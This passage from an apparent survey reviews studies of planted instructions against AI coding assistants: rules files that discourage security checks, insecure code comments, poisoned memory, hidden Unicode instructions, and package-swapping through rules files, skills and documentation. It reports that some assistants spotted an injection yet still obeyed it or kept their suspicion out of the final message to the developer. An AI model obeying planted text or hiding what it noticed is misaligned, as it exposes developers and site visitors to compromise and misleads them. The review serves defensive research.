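Ordinary tests also do little to catch a missing security check, because most of them use valid input, which the code handles correctly without the check. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* calls patches that pass every test but contain a security flaw "functionally correct yet vulnerable". Both attackers and well-meaning developers can cause an assistant to write such patches.

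Obedience to these instructions is also harder to count, because omitting a check leaves no command in a log to search for. Researchers therefore measure how often the finished code is vulnerable.

### Rules files that discourage defensive code

The most direct test of this request is *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (October 2026). Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller planted rules files in real C and C++ projects and tested whether the code that assistants then wrote was secure. They used 36 of the 318 tasks in SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which the assistant has to fill a gap in an existing project. They chose three tasks for each of 12 classes of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, and considered only projects whose tasks had finished within five minutes in a trial run.

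For each class of weakness, the researchers prepared two files, drafted by the language model Kimi K2.6 and revised by hand. Both versions presented the checks that guard against that weakness as bad engineering, on the grounds that the component that admits data should do all the validation. The recommending version had about 400 words and left some room for judgement. The insisting version had 601 to 702 words and made the same rule strict, with added pressure about speed and a narrower definition of correct code. Neither version named a weakness or used words such as "security".

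The team tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each assistant attempted every task once without a rules file, once with the recommending file and once with the insisting file. The developer's request was the same each time and didn't mention security.

A completion counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to crash the flawed version of that code. The team also ran each project's own unit tests to check that the program still worked. Between 80% and 92% of completions passed these tests, with or without a planted file.

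The files had no consistent effect on security. The share of secure completions rose in four of the six comparisons (three assistants, two versions of the file). The changes ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and the largest amounted to three tasks.

Results on individual tasks changed more than those small net changes suggest. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 204 pairs of completions, each containing the same assistant's attempts at a task with and without a file. In 30 pairs, only one attempt was secure. It was the one without the file in 15 pairs and the one with the file in the other 15, so the pooled effect was zero.

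The study could have missed quite a large effect on a single assistant. If five tasks changed and all five changed for the worse, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). With six tasks, the figure is about 3%. The researchers therefore treat any shift of fewer than six of the 36 tasks (17 percentage points) as indistinguishable from chance. The pooled result is more precise. A cautious calculation, which allows for each attempt without a file appearing in two pairs, puts the average effect within about seven points of zero. That range would be somewhat wider if the three assistants tend to make mistakes on the same tasks.

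Forceful wording did not visibly help the attacker, and it made the file more noticeable. Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the forcefully worded file in their reasoning more often than the one worded as a recommendation. DeepSeek called the forceful file an attack in a third of its sessions, but never called the recommendation one. In ReadSecBench, direct orders worked better than suggestions, but there the agent could skip a suggested step as optional. A coding convention applies to the whole task whether it is worded as advice or as an order, which may be why forceful wording added so little.

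### What the assistants told the developer

Claude Code clearly noticed the planted files, since it named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. On one task with the recommending file, it wrote "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks" and warned the developer that a malformed input could still cause a fault. That code was insecure, while the code from the attempt without the file was secure.

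Qwen and DeepSeek rarely named the file in their final message to the developer, even when they had discussed it at length in their reasoning. Across the study, the reasoning in 18 sessions described the file as an attack, but only four of those sessions' final messages named it. Alert rates based on final messages would therefore leave out most of the suspicion these two models expressed in their reasoning.

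Suspicion didn't reliably protect the code either. In the 18 sessions where the assistant was suspicious, its code was less secure than in its attempt without the file in three and more secure in two. On one task, DeepSeek recognised the insisting file as adversarial and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code. It also wrote insecure code on the same task with the recommending file, which it never mentioned. The planted text may not have caused either failure.

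The result is less reassuring than it looks because the crashing input used as the security test detects only the one flaw each task was built around. An assistant could have dropped several other checks, as the file recommended, and still passed. The researchers also ran each task once per condition. They had no harmless rules file for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having any rules file. The set-up did favour the attacker in some respects, though, since the planted file was the only instruction file in the project and matched the weakness the task could produce.

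### Insecure requests in code comments

A second study from the same month, *Hidden in the Comments*, seems to show the opposite. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) put insecure instructions in code comments and found vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of completions, depending on the model. On ordinary coding tasks, the same models wrote vulnerable code in 1.7% to 5.1% of completions.

They tested ten models on their own, without any surrounding tool. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. Each model received 700 unfinished Python web functions covering ten kinds of weakness, such as code that lets a visitor tamper with database queries. A to-do comment inside each function described insecure behavior for the missing code. For the benign comparison, each model completed 700 ordinary Python tasks in the same format.

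Munir and colleagues ran five automatic detectors on the completions and counted a completion as vulnerable if any detector found a weakness of medium severity or worse. The detectors rated 86.2% to 91.0% of the vulnerable completions as high or critical. One detector matched known patterns of bad code, so it might have been tuned to exactly what the comments requested. Without it, the vulnerability rates fell to between about 62% and 79% for eight of the models and between 46% and 54% for the other two, still far above the benign figures.

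Four of the ten were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The other six had received further training to follow instructions, and one might expect that training to make them more obedient to a planted comment. The base models averaged 86.5% and the instruction-tuned models 84.5%. In three cases, the team could compare a base model with its own tuned version:

| Model family | Parameters | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
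|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Micro | 3 billion | 92.3% | 84.1% |

Tuning lowered the rate slightly each time, so the behaviour doesn't come from training models to obey. A base model probably writes the insecure code because code in its training data usually does what the preceding comment describes.

Munir and colleagues then tested how many of the vulnerable completions a later screening step would catch. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, flagged 21.4% of them. A program that traces user input to risky operations flagged 32.1%, and a small language model acting as judge flagged 71.0%. Together, the three caught 78.4%. Since about 85% of completions were vulnerable on average, roughly 18% of everything the models wrote under attack would have been vulnerable and passed all three screens. The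 true figure is uncertain because the screens also helped decide which completions counted as vulnerable, and no person settled disagreements among the detectors. When the team excluded each screen from the reference used to score it, the judge's share fell to 67.9%.

### What the comment study does not isolate

The difference between 85% and 4% may not be due to the planted comment alone, because the two sets of tasks also differed. Every function in the attack set took data from a web visitor and passed it to a sensitive operation, while most tasks in the benign set offered little opportunity for a security flaw. A model given the attack functions with harmless comments might well have produced vulnerable code much more often than 4% of the time, but nobody tested this. Munir and colleagues say that their ratio of 17 to 49 between the two conditions reflects both the instruction and the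 kind of task.

They give two reasons for not running the paired version. They had written the benign tasks independently, so no attack function had a harmless counterpart. Their detectors also evaluate the code as a whole, so if the surrounding function was already risky, the detectors would have flagged it with either comment.

A separate problem is that the prompt instructed the model to complete every part marked by a to-do comment, so following the comment was what the user had requested. In one of the published examples, the comment specifies a function that runs any system command a visitor names. A model could make that safer by accepting only a fixed list of commands, but no faithful version of the function is free of risk. This differs considerably from a planted note that adds a weakness to a task the developer described separately. The prompt also instructed the model to delete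 the comments and return only code, which gave it little opportunity to include a warning.

For these reasons, the 77% to 92% is best read as the rate at which small models write insecure code when someone asks for it inside a source file. It is weak evidence about commercial assistants, which use much larger models with more safety training. Munir and colleagues give one example with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused a direct request to let user input set administrator rights but wrote that code when a to-do comment asked for it. They present this only as an illustration.

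### Flaws that assistants copy without being asked

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) showed that assistants can pick up a weakness from a project's existing code even when the project contains no planted instruction. The assistant reads nearby code to learn the project's conventions, and if that code lacks a check, the new code often lacks it too.

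Sun and colleagues' main experiment used 20 places in five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg, where developers had once fixed a memory flaw. They removed the code at each place and wrote a description of what it should do, without mentioning the flaw. They then found similar code elsewhere in the same project and made two copies of the project, one with the relevant check in the similar code and one without it. The task was the same in both copies. They also confirmed that their edits neither removed the original flaw nor added another route to it.

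Each of five assistants attempted every task five times in each copy, for 100 runs per copy. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, produced code that compiled and withstood the crashing input in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Across the five assistants, this gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models are also affected.

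Did the assistants know better? Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the insecure code they had just written and, in a separate branch of the conversation, to explain why they had written it that way. They also checked whether the original final message had warned the developer about the flaw:

| Model | Found the flaw when asked to review | Said it followed similarly flawed code | Had warned the developer unasked |
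|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

So in at least 64.2% of cases, the assistants could identify the defect but had still reproduced it when they wrote the code, probably because they treated matching the project's existing code as part of doing the job well. Asking an assistant to review the finished code may therefore be worth a developer's time.

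The size of the effect depended on the developer's prompt. When the developer asked the assistant to follow the project's existing style, the gaps between the two copies widened to between 39 and 55 points. Warnings about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed them to between 11 and 32 points. Many legitimate rules files ask for consistency with existing code. Sun and colleagues tested that request in the prompt, not in a rules file, but their result suggests that a well-meant instruction can lower security in a project that already has flaws.

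The 35.4-point gap compares a good example with a bad one, so it can't be split into harm from the bad example and help from the good one. Sun and colleagues could separate these effects only in another experiment, with 96 tasks that asked for a new web application beside unrelated finished ones. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The gap was much larger in the C and C++ projects, probably because the assistant had to rely more on surrounding code. The team had also selected those tasks because the project contained something similar to copy.

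With that caution, several hundred words of advice against checks in the planted rules files left security roughly unchanged, while a nearby function without the check lowered it a great deal. One explanation is that an example shows the assistant exactly what to write, while a general principle still has to be applied to the case at hand. Santos de Moura and colleagues also kept each project's original code in every condition, so if that code contained the right checks, the assistants may have copied them despite the planted file.

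### Why a flaw needs a control run

Suppose a researcher plants an instruction to skip validation in the insecure copies of Sun and colleagues' projects, and GPT-5.6 Sol then fails the security test in 60% of runs. The instruction would account for only about two percentage points of that, because the assistant fails in 58% of runs on those copies without it. A researcher who ran no control would report a compliance rate of 60%. If the 60% came from the secure copies, where the assistant fails in only 9% of runs without the instruction, the instruction would account for 51 points.

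The control runs therefore need the same task, the same surrounding code and the same test for the flaw. Munir and colleagues did not meet these conditions. Santos de Moura and colleagues did, though with few runs.

Claude Code's message about adding no checks, together with the secure attempt without the file, suggests that the planted file may have caused the flaw in that run. But even a well-documented single case can mislead, because across the study the file coincided with a secure result as often as with an insecure one. A report of only the failures would have had 15 apparently convincing examples.

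*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the code that four chat assistants wrote for the same tasks with and without a preference for an insecure technique stored in their memory feature. In 300 Python answers, ChatGPT (with GPT-4o) wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time without the stored preference and 64% with it, a rise of 11 points. About five-sixths of the flaws would therefore probably have appeared anyway. Across all the assistants and programming languages, the average rise ranged from 2.7 points to 50.3, and was largest for Qwen on Go tasks.

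Two differences may explain why the stored preferences had an effect and the planted rules files did not. Each preference named the weak technique that suited the task, while the rules files stated a broad principle. The preferences also came from the user, whose instructions a chat assistant is expected to follow. ChatGPT warned about the risk in 27.6% of its vulnerable answers when the preference was in memory and in 67.4% when the same words were in the current prompt, although the code was about equally insecure in both cases.

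*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which SWE-agent, an automated program for fixing bugs, received false bug reports written to make it undo earlier security fixes. It reintroduced the old flaw in 13 of 14 cases. A control matters less here because an assistant doing another job would rarely remove a past security fix by accident. The reports almost certainly caused these results. SWE-agent's job was to act on the reports, which gave them an advantage over a planted comment.

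For the subtler request to leave checks out of new code, the main obstacle is the number of runs. If two attempts at the same task differ in security by chance in a share D of cases, detecting a true effect of size d with 80% probability takes roughly

n = 7.84 × D / d²

tasks for each assistant. In the rules-file study, D was 30 out of 204, or about 15%. An effect of 10 percentage points would then take about 115 tasks, and an effect of 5 points about 460, against the 36 that the study used. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to run all 318 SecRepoBench tasks at least three times in each condition and to add a harmless rules file as a further control. Even with a single run per condition, 318 tasks would be enough to detect an effect of about six points.

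## Instructions to use an attacker's package or load an external script

In March 2025, the company Pillar Security showed that a poisoned rules file could make Cursor add an attacker's script to a web page. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes a file that looked like ordinary advice to a human reader but also contained instructions in Unicode characters that editors don't display and a model can read. When asked for a simple HTML page, Cursor wrote one that loaded a script from the attacker's site, and its reply did not mention the script.

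According to SC World's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text presented the script as a security measure under company policy and told the assistant not to mention it in its replies. The assistant complied, and GitHub Copilot did the same in a second demonstration. A script in a web page runs in every visitor's browser, so the main victims may be the site's visitors rather than the developer.

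Pillar reported the problem to both companies, and both answered that users are responsible for checking what they accept. In May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps someone who reads the file on GitHub's website, but not a developer who copies it from a forum.

No published study seems to measure how often assistants obey instructions to use an attacker's package or load an external script, and Pillar doesn't say how many attempts it made. The main runs in *Your AI, My Shell* counted terminal commands, and every attack by Zhu and colleagues aimed to steal data through planted code. The closest figure is 88.2%, from the extra test in *Your AI, My Shell*, where the assistant wrote planted commands into a Python program. But Pillar hid its instructions and targeted a web page, so its success rate could be quite different.

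### How to count a swapped package

Requests to use an attacker's package are much better measured. Forever Security's tests ended in a package install, but the number of attempts is unknown. Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed rates. In their October 2026 study, they planted instructions in rules files for the assistant to replace a well-known Python package with one the attacker controls, an attack they call PackHallu.

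The tasks came from three benchmarks. BigCodeBench supplied 981 tasks in which the assistant writes a complete program file from a description. DS-1000 supplied data-science problems based on questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. RefactorBench supplied 43 tasks that reorganise code across several files of a real open-source project. The tasks covered ten packages, including numpy (numerical work), pandas (data tables) and matplotlib (charts).

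Wang and colleagues built a harmless stand-in for each package. It worked like the real one but also printed a message when a program used it, to prove it had run. They put the stand-ins on a private copy of PyPI and did not install them in advance, so the assistant had to fetch them as it would in a real attack.

The study reports how often the code imported the attacker's package, as a share of the tasks where the control run imported the real package. It also reports how often the attacker's package ran, as a share of the tasks where the real package ran in the control.

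These rates are easier to interpret than the rates for missing security checks. An assistant has almost no reason to import a package with one particular invented name unless something tells it to, so the planted text accounts for nearly all of the measured rate.

### How much the tuning contributed

Wang and colleagues tuned the wording against a substitute assistant that they ran themselves, using tasks that they then left out of the test. They compared it with a standard hand-written attack, which uses stock prompt injection phrases to override the model's earlier instructions. The table shows results on BigCodeBench for five open models in the OpenHands tool, averaged over five packages:

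| Model | Hand-written: imported | Hand-written: ran | Tuned: imported | Tuned: ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11% | 2% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 10% | 9% | 94% | 86% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 10% | 7% | 68% | 63% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash 30B | 18% | 14% | 84% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 25% | 92% | 87% |
| Average | 15.0% | 11.4% | 79.3% | 67.7% |

Wang and colleagues report a more than fivefold improvement over the hand-written attack, which they treat as the next best method. However, an older automatic tuning method they also tested did better than the hand-written attack, with published rates averaging 44.9% for imports and 33.8% for programs that ran. The improvement over that method is about twofold.

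The low rates for hand-written text don't show that the models recognised an attack. A second hand-written version repeated a plain request to use the attacker's package, without any override phrases. The code imported the package in 13.6% of tasks on average, about the same as the 15.0% for the version full of suspicious phrases. Both requests were short passages among many thousands of words of other input, and the models may mostly have overlooked them.

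In these main tests, the substitute assistant used the same model and tool as the target, so the 79.3% figure applies to an attacker who has correctly guessed which assistant the victim uses. The tuned text also worked on other models and tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, but its success rate varied widely.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the smallest model, show why it is useful to also measure whether the attacker's package runs. The model imported the package in 58% of tasks, but the package ran in only 28%. Programs that crash reduce the number of victims, but they don't make the model more secure.

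### What lowered the rate

Across the five models, the tuned text replaced pandas in 86.2% of tasks but numpy in only 70.0%. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with every method did worse on packages with more downloads, with a median correlation of −0.69 between popularity and the import rate. They suggest that models keep the correct names of popular packages because they have seen them so often in training.

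That explanation is reasonable, but five packages is a small sample. If popularity had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would still appear by chance about one time in five. The agreement between methods adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same five packages.

The rate dropped more when the tasks changed. The text that Wang and colleagues had tuned on BigCodeBench tasks led to imports in 53.3% of cases on DS-1000 but only 18.6% on RefactorBench. If each of the 43 RefactorBench tasks was tried once, 18.6% is 8 tasks, and with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%.

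Wang and colleagues think the rate fell on RefactorBench because the assistant reads a whole project's code, so the planted text is a smaller share of what it reads. This can't fully explain the drop, since the rate had already fallen by 26 points on DS-1000, which has no surrounding project. In refactoring, the existing files also already import the real package. An assistant that follows the project's current code will keep that import, just as the assistants Sun and colleagues tested copied flaws from nearby code. RefactorBench also involved five different packages, so the study can't separate these causes.

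Whatever the cause, the 79.3% may not apply to everyday work. Many developers use assistants mainly to change existing projects, and the only rate measured for that kind of task is the lowest one.

The rules file may have been unusually favourable to the attacker. In the one input that Wang and colleagues break down, the file had 336 harmless tokens and 139 planted ones, so the planted text made up 29% of the file, though only 1% of everything the model received. A longer file might have weakened the attack.

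### Why most of the failed attacks were not refusals

Compliance rates don't show why an attack failed, so Wang and colleagues read the full records of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 87 tasks that called for numpy. They had planted the malicious instruction in CLAUDE.md.

| What Claude Code did | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used the attacker's package and cited the file as policy | 22 | 25.3% |
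| Used the attacker's package without comment | 2 | 2.3% |
| Recognised an attack and complied anyway | 3 | 3.4% |
| Refused because the instruction looked suspicious | 16 | 18.4% |
| Tried the attacker's package, then returned to numpy when the import failed | 33 | 37.9% |
| Used numpy and ignored the planted text | 11 | 12.6% |

The attack succeeded in the 27 tasks (31%) in the first three rows. Claude Code refused in only 16 of the 60 tasks where the attack failed, or 18% of all tasks, so the attack's 69% failure rate overstates how often it refused.

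The 33 recoveries were the most common outcome. In those runs, Claude Code followed the planted instruction and wrote the import, ran the program, and got an error because the package wasn't on the machine. It then went back to numpy without trying to install the package. In the paper's printed example, the model called the instruction a probable prompt injection only after the error appeared. So in these runs, the missing package blocked the attack before Claude Code became cautious.

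Claude Code wrote code that used the attacker's package at some point in 60 of the 87 tasks (69%), counting both successes and recoveries. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not install the stand-ins beforehand, because that would have made the attack easier. If the package had already been installed, the final rate could have been as high as 69%, though Claude Code might still have noticed the problem in some runs.

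In three cases, the model recognized the injection but did not resist it. In one of them, it identified the injection in its reasoning and planned to tell the developer. But it kept the attacker's package, and its final message told the developer to install it without warning them about the injection. Santos de Moura and colleagues also saw assistants call a rules file an attack in their reasoning but leave this out of their final messages.

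In both published refusals, Claude Code named the planted line, explained that the package might be malicious, and used numpy instead. In one of them, it also advised the developer to check the rest of the file.

The paper describes the 87 tasks as the whole numpy subset of BigCodeBench, but elsewhere it lists 267 numpy tasks for testing. The 87 are probably the tasks in which Claude Code imported numpy in its control runs, because 27 out of 87 is exactly the import rate the paper reports for Claude Code and numpy. They cover only one model and one package, and numpy was the hardest of the five packages to replace.

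### Packages recommended in skills

Skills, like rules files, are standing guidance that developers copy from strangers. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) edited skills so that the model would prefer an attacker's package, a technique they call dependency steering. Their main tests targeted `requests`, a Python package that programs use to fetch data from websites.

Their measure counts a success when the attacker's package appears anywhere in the parts of an answer that decide what a developer installs:

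THR(S) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[P ∈ Deps(M(S, q))]

Here Q is the set of programming requests, q is one of them, and M(S, q) is the model's answer with the skill S loaded. Deps extracts the packages named in import statements, installation commands and dependency lists, and P is the attacker's package. The bracket equals 1 if P is among those packages and 0 otherwise. This measure is looser than the import rate of Wang and colleagues, since a single installation command is enough, and nobody ran the code.

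The researchers tested five open models on two kinds of requests, some written by a language model and others taken from Stack Overflow. They compared a skill that plainly recommended the package with one whose wording they had tuned by automated search. These figures average the two sets of requests of each kind:

| Model | Generated requests: plain | Generated requests: tuned | Stack Overflow: plain | Stack Overflow: tuned |
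|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 79% | 7% | 56% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 36% | 9% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 89% | 21% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 62% | 94% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 84% | 99% | 22% | 63% |

Plain recommendations succeeded far more often here on the Qwen coding models than the hand-written attacks did in the PackHallu tests, at least on generated requests. These models received a skill and a single question, without the long instructions that a tool like OpenHands adds, so they had fewer other instructions to follow. On real programmers' questions, plain recommendations never averaged more than 22%. The published percentages imply that many of the Qwen results are based on only 20 to 40 requests.

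The tuned rates are probably closer to the maximum than to a typical result. Liu, Hsu and colleagues designed their search to reward text that looks like legitimate guidance, but for these measurements they rewarded only success. The rates might have been lower if the skills had also had to look harmless. Longer skills also reduced the rate for most models. When the skill went from short to medium length, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 93.6% to 58.1%, while the 32-billion version stayed at 100%.

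Popular packages were not safer in this study. Averaged over the five models, the tuned skills succeeded 83% of the time with a target modelled on numpy and 73% with one modelled on django, a web framework that developers download far less often. Both studies tested so few packages that it is hard to know which pattern would hold more generally.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested no commercial assistants and measured only what the models wrote. *PhantomSkill* (2026) gives some reason to expect lower rates in commercial assistants. In its tests of recent coding assistants, plain malicious instructions in a skill file never triggered the attack. An attack that hid the harmful behaviour in the skill's own program succeeded 58.8% of the time. Like the test files planted by Zhu and colleagues, that program could do damage without the model having to obey a malicious instruction.

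*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites a similar contrast found by Qu and colleagues. Explicit instructions never succeeded against strong defences, but the same harmful content succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when it was in documentation that the assistant reused.

### Poisoned documentation

An earlier study, *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025), tested systems that search a collection of documents for each programming question and give the model the best matches along with the question. The attacker plants a package in copies of code documentation and adds them to the collection. An attack counts as successful if the answer's import statements include that package.

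According to the abstract, success rates exceed 50% for popular packages such as matplotlib, but the result depends heavily on the model. For matplotlib, the rate was 67.7% on GPT-4o-mini, 27.4% on DeepSeek-V3, 25.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19.4% on DeepSeek-R1, 9.7% on GPT-4o and 3.2% on GPT-4-Turbo. On average, 7.4 of the ten documents retrieved for these questions were poisoned. Even so, five of the six models imported the real package most of the time.

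The word "malware" in a package's name clearly didn't put the models off. Ye, Su and Qian tried five invented names for a substitute for seaborn, another charting package, and one of the names included that word. The attack succeeded in 38% of attempts with that name, averaged over the same six models, and in 17% to 30% with the other four. Each model answered only about 15 questions per name, so the difference may be due to chance. A developer who read the code would have been far more likely to notice the "malware" name than the others.

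These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none worked inside a coding tool. A March 2026 test by Mickey Shmueli brings the idea closer to current practice. Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, served Claude Code two poisoned guides through Context Hub, a service that supplies assistants with documentation from volunteers. Each guide covered a payment or banking service and required a package that did not exist. Shmueli ran three Claude models 80 times each:

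| Model | Wrote the fake package into the project | Added it to CLAUDE.md | Warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

In some Sonnet runs, the assistant warned about the package but still wrote it into the project. The guides also asked the assistant to record the package as a project standard, and the middle column shows compliance with that request. Opus never added the fake package to the code or the list of dependencies, but it wrote the package into CLAUDE.md in 15 runs, all with the same guide. Counting only poisoned code would have given Opus a perfect score, even though it passed the planted instruction on to the next session in those runs.

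Shmueli develops a competing documentation service, so he has an interest in the result. The set-up also helped the attack, because the assistant's standing instructions told it to follow the setup steps in the documentation. An assistant that found the same guide on its own might have been more careful, so the rates may not apply to that case.

### Wrong names and wrong sources

Models are better at avoiding a misspelled package than one from an unfamiliar source. When Liu, Hsu and colleagues plainly recommended a package whose name was a slight misspelling of `requests`, it appeared in 0% to 14% of answers, probably because the models treated the name as a typo and corrected it. With tuned wording, it appeared in 61% to 100%. Ye, Su and Qian also found lower rates for most misspelled names.

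*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found the same thing in working assistants. In its tests, the developer asked only for a newly copied project to be set up, and the attacker had altered only the project's setup documents. The assistants corrected obvious misspellings of package names in essentially every run, but they sometimes accepted more plausible variants that differed from the real name only in how its parts were separated.

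When the documents directed the installer to an untrusted registry, however, the assistants installed from it almost every time. The same happened with the registries for JavaScript and Rust packages. It is also normal for a project to ask for an extra source. By the paper's count, more than 5,500 README files on GitHub specify one. An assistant that objected to all of them would annoy many developers, whereas a misspelled name is nearly always a mistake.

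The compliance rate for instructions to use an attacker's package depends on which sign shows that the package is suspicious. A test that uses an obvious misspelling of a package name may measure whether the assistant corrects spelling, while the same assistant may almost never resist when only the registry is changed.

### Whether scanners find the planted text

If assistants don't reliably refuse planted instructions, developers could try to detect them before an assistant reads them. Wang and colleagues tested five prompt injection detectors on 100 clean rules files and 100 copies with their tuned text inserted. One detector missed every poisoned file and two missed about half. The best two missed 20% and 21%, but wrongly flagged 34% and 11% of the clean files.

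Those false alarms would far outnumber the correct alerts if, say, one rules file in 100 were poisoned, which is probably a pessimistic guess. Of 10,000 files, the detector with the 11% false-alarm rate would flag 79 of the 100 poisoned ones and 1,089 clean ones, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. Such detectors look for instructions to an AI, and a rules file consists of them.

Package names may be easier to check than tone. Liu, Hsu and colleagues' attack stopped working when they removed the attacker's package name from the skill or heavily obscured it, but light disguises barely reduced its success rate. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a fixed program that checked each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap. Security advice in the prompt helped only with the kind of problem it named. A check at installation would not have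 stopped Pillar's attack, though, because a web page loads an outside script without installing anything.

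## Whether the model or the tool around it sets the rate

The tuned text that Wang and colleagues planted led Claude Code to import the attacker's package in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the package. The same text led Cursor to import it in 69% to 98%. A developer choosing between the two products as sold would reasonably prefer Claude Code on this evidence. But Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cursor ran either Composer 2.5 or whatever model its Auto setting picked, so the gap could come from the model, the tool, or how the two interact.

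If the model determines how often an assistant obeys planted instructions, a developer can keep the same tool and switch to a more resistant model. If the tool determines it, switching models will help little, and the fix has to come from the company that makes the tool. Separating the two effects requires changing either the model or the tool while holding the other fixed, which several of the studies did for part of their data.

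### Two models in two tools

*Your AI, My Shell* has the simplest test of whether the model or the tool sets the rate. It ran the same 314 planted requests on the TypeScript project with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

| Tool | Model | Ran the planted command | Ran only ordinary commands | Ran no command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 8.0% | 24.8% |
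| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 44.9% | 11.5% |

Both models obeyed the planted instructions less often in Copilot than in Cursor, by 17 percentage points for Claude and 36 for Gemini. Averaged over the two tools, the models are almost level, at 61% and 59%, so on these figures the tool matters more than the model. But Gemini obeyed more often than Claude in Cursor and less often in Copilot, so which model is safer here depends on the tool.

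Some of the Cursor figures are slightly wrong. The two Cursor rows add up to more than 100%, and the paper's breakdown of failures gives 73.9% for Gemini in Cursor, while the main text gives 76.8%. With 314 requests per pairing, differences of less than about eight points could also be due to chance, so Gemini's lead in Cursor may not be real. Neither problem is large enough to explain Gemini's 11-point deficit in Copilot or both drops between tools.

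The last two columns show that Claude ran no commands in about a quarter of runs in either tool, and Gemini ran none in about an eighth, so this rate seems to depend on the model. The tool affected whether the commands that the assistant did run included the planted one. In Copilot, Gemini kept working but skipped the planted step in 45% of runs. Copilot may give a rules file less weight or put it in a different place in the model's input, but nobody can check this without the conversations.

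The tool's effect also varied with the request. Claude carried out all nine requests to extract stored system passwords in Cursor but only two of the nine in Copilot. Gemini, however, obeyed more requests to search files for credentials in Copilot (six of six) than in Cursor (three of six). These counts are small, but they suggest that Copilot did not simply reduce obedience by the same amount across models and requests.

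Cursor's Auto setting, at 83.4%, was 14 points above Claude in the same tool, so the study's headline rates don't describe Cursor in general.

### The same model in Codex and OpenCode

Zhu and colleagues planted working code rather than instructions, and ran GPT-5.4 in both Codex and OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. The attack succeeded in 22.6% of 641 runs in Codex and about a third as often in OpenCode (7.7% of 636 runs). Replacing GPT-5.4 with its successor, GPT-5.5, made no detectable difference in Codex, where the attack succeeded in 23.0% of 640 runs.

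Attacks succeeded less often with OpenCode than with Codex, but other measurements suggest this isn't because OpenCode is more careful. OpenCode warned the developer in 6.0% of runs, against 10.5% for Codex, and completed the developer's task in 20.6%, against 36.8%. The paper elsewhere gives 64.3% for what seem to be the same Codex runs, so the size of the gap in task completion is uncertain. An assistant that does less of the job has fewer occasions to run the planted code. When the task was to run the tests, the attack succeeded in 13.1% of OpenCode runs and 44.7% of Codex runs. Doing less work probably isn't the whole explanation, since task completion fell by less than half and successful attacks fell by two-thirds.

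Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 6.6% of 610 runs, but Zhu and colleagues overstate this result when they call it consistently the most resistant. The difference from OpenCode's 7.7% could easily be due to chance. On bug fixes, the attack succeeded in 7 of 153 runs with Claude Code but only 1 of 160 with OpenCode. In smaller tests with ordinary skills loaded, the rate was 9.0% for Claude Code and 4.7% for OpenCode.

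A more serious problem is that the published results record no completed tasks in those 610 Claude Code runs. In the smaller runs with skills, Claude Code completed 15.7% of tasks, so the check for task success may have failed in the main run. But if Claude Code wasn't finishing the work, its 6.6% rate is weak evidence of how it would treat planted code in a normal session.

### One tuned text in six tools and twelve models

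Wang and colleagues made the widest comparison for planted instructions in rules files. They tuned the text against Qwen3-Coder 30B in OpenHands, an open-source tool, then reused it unchanged in other settings.

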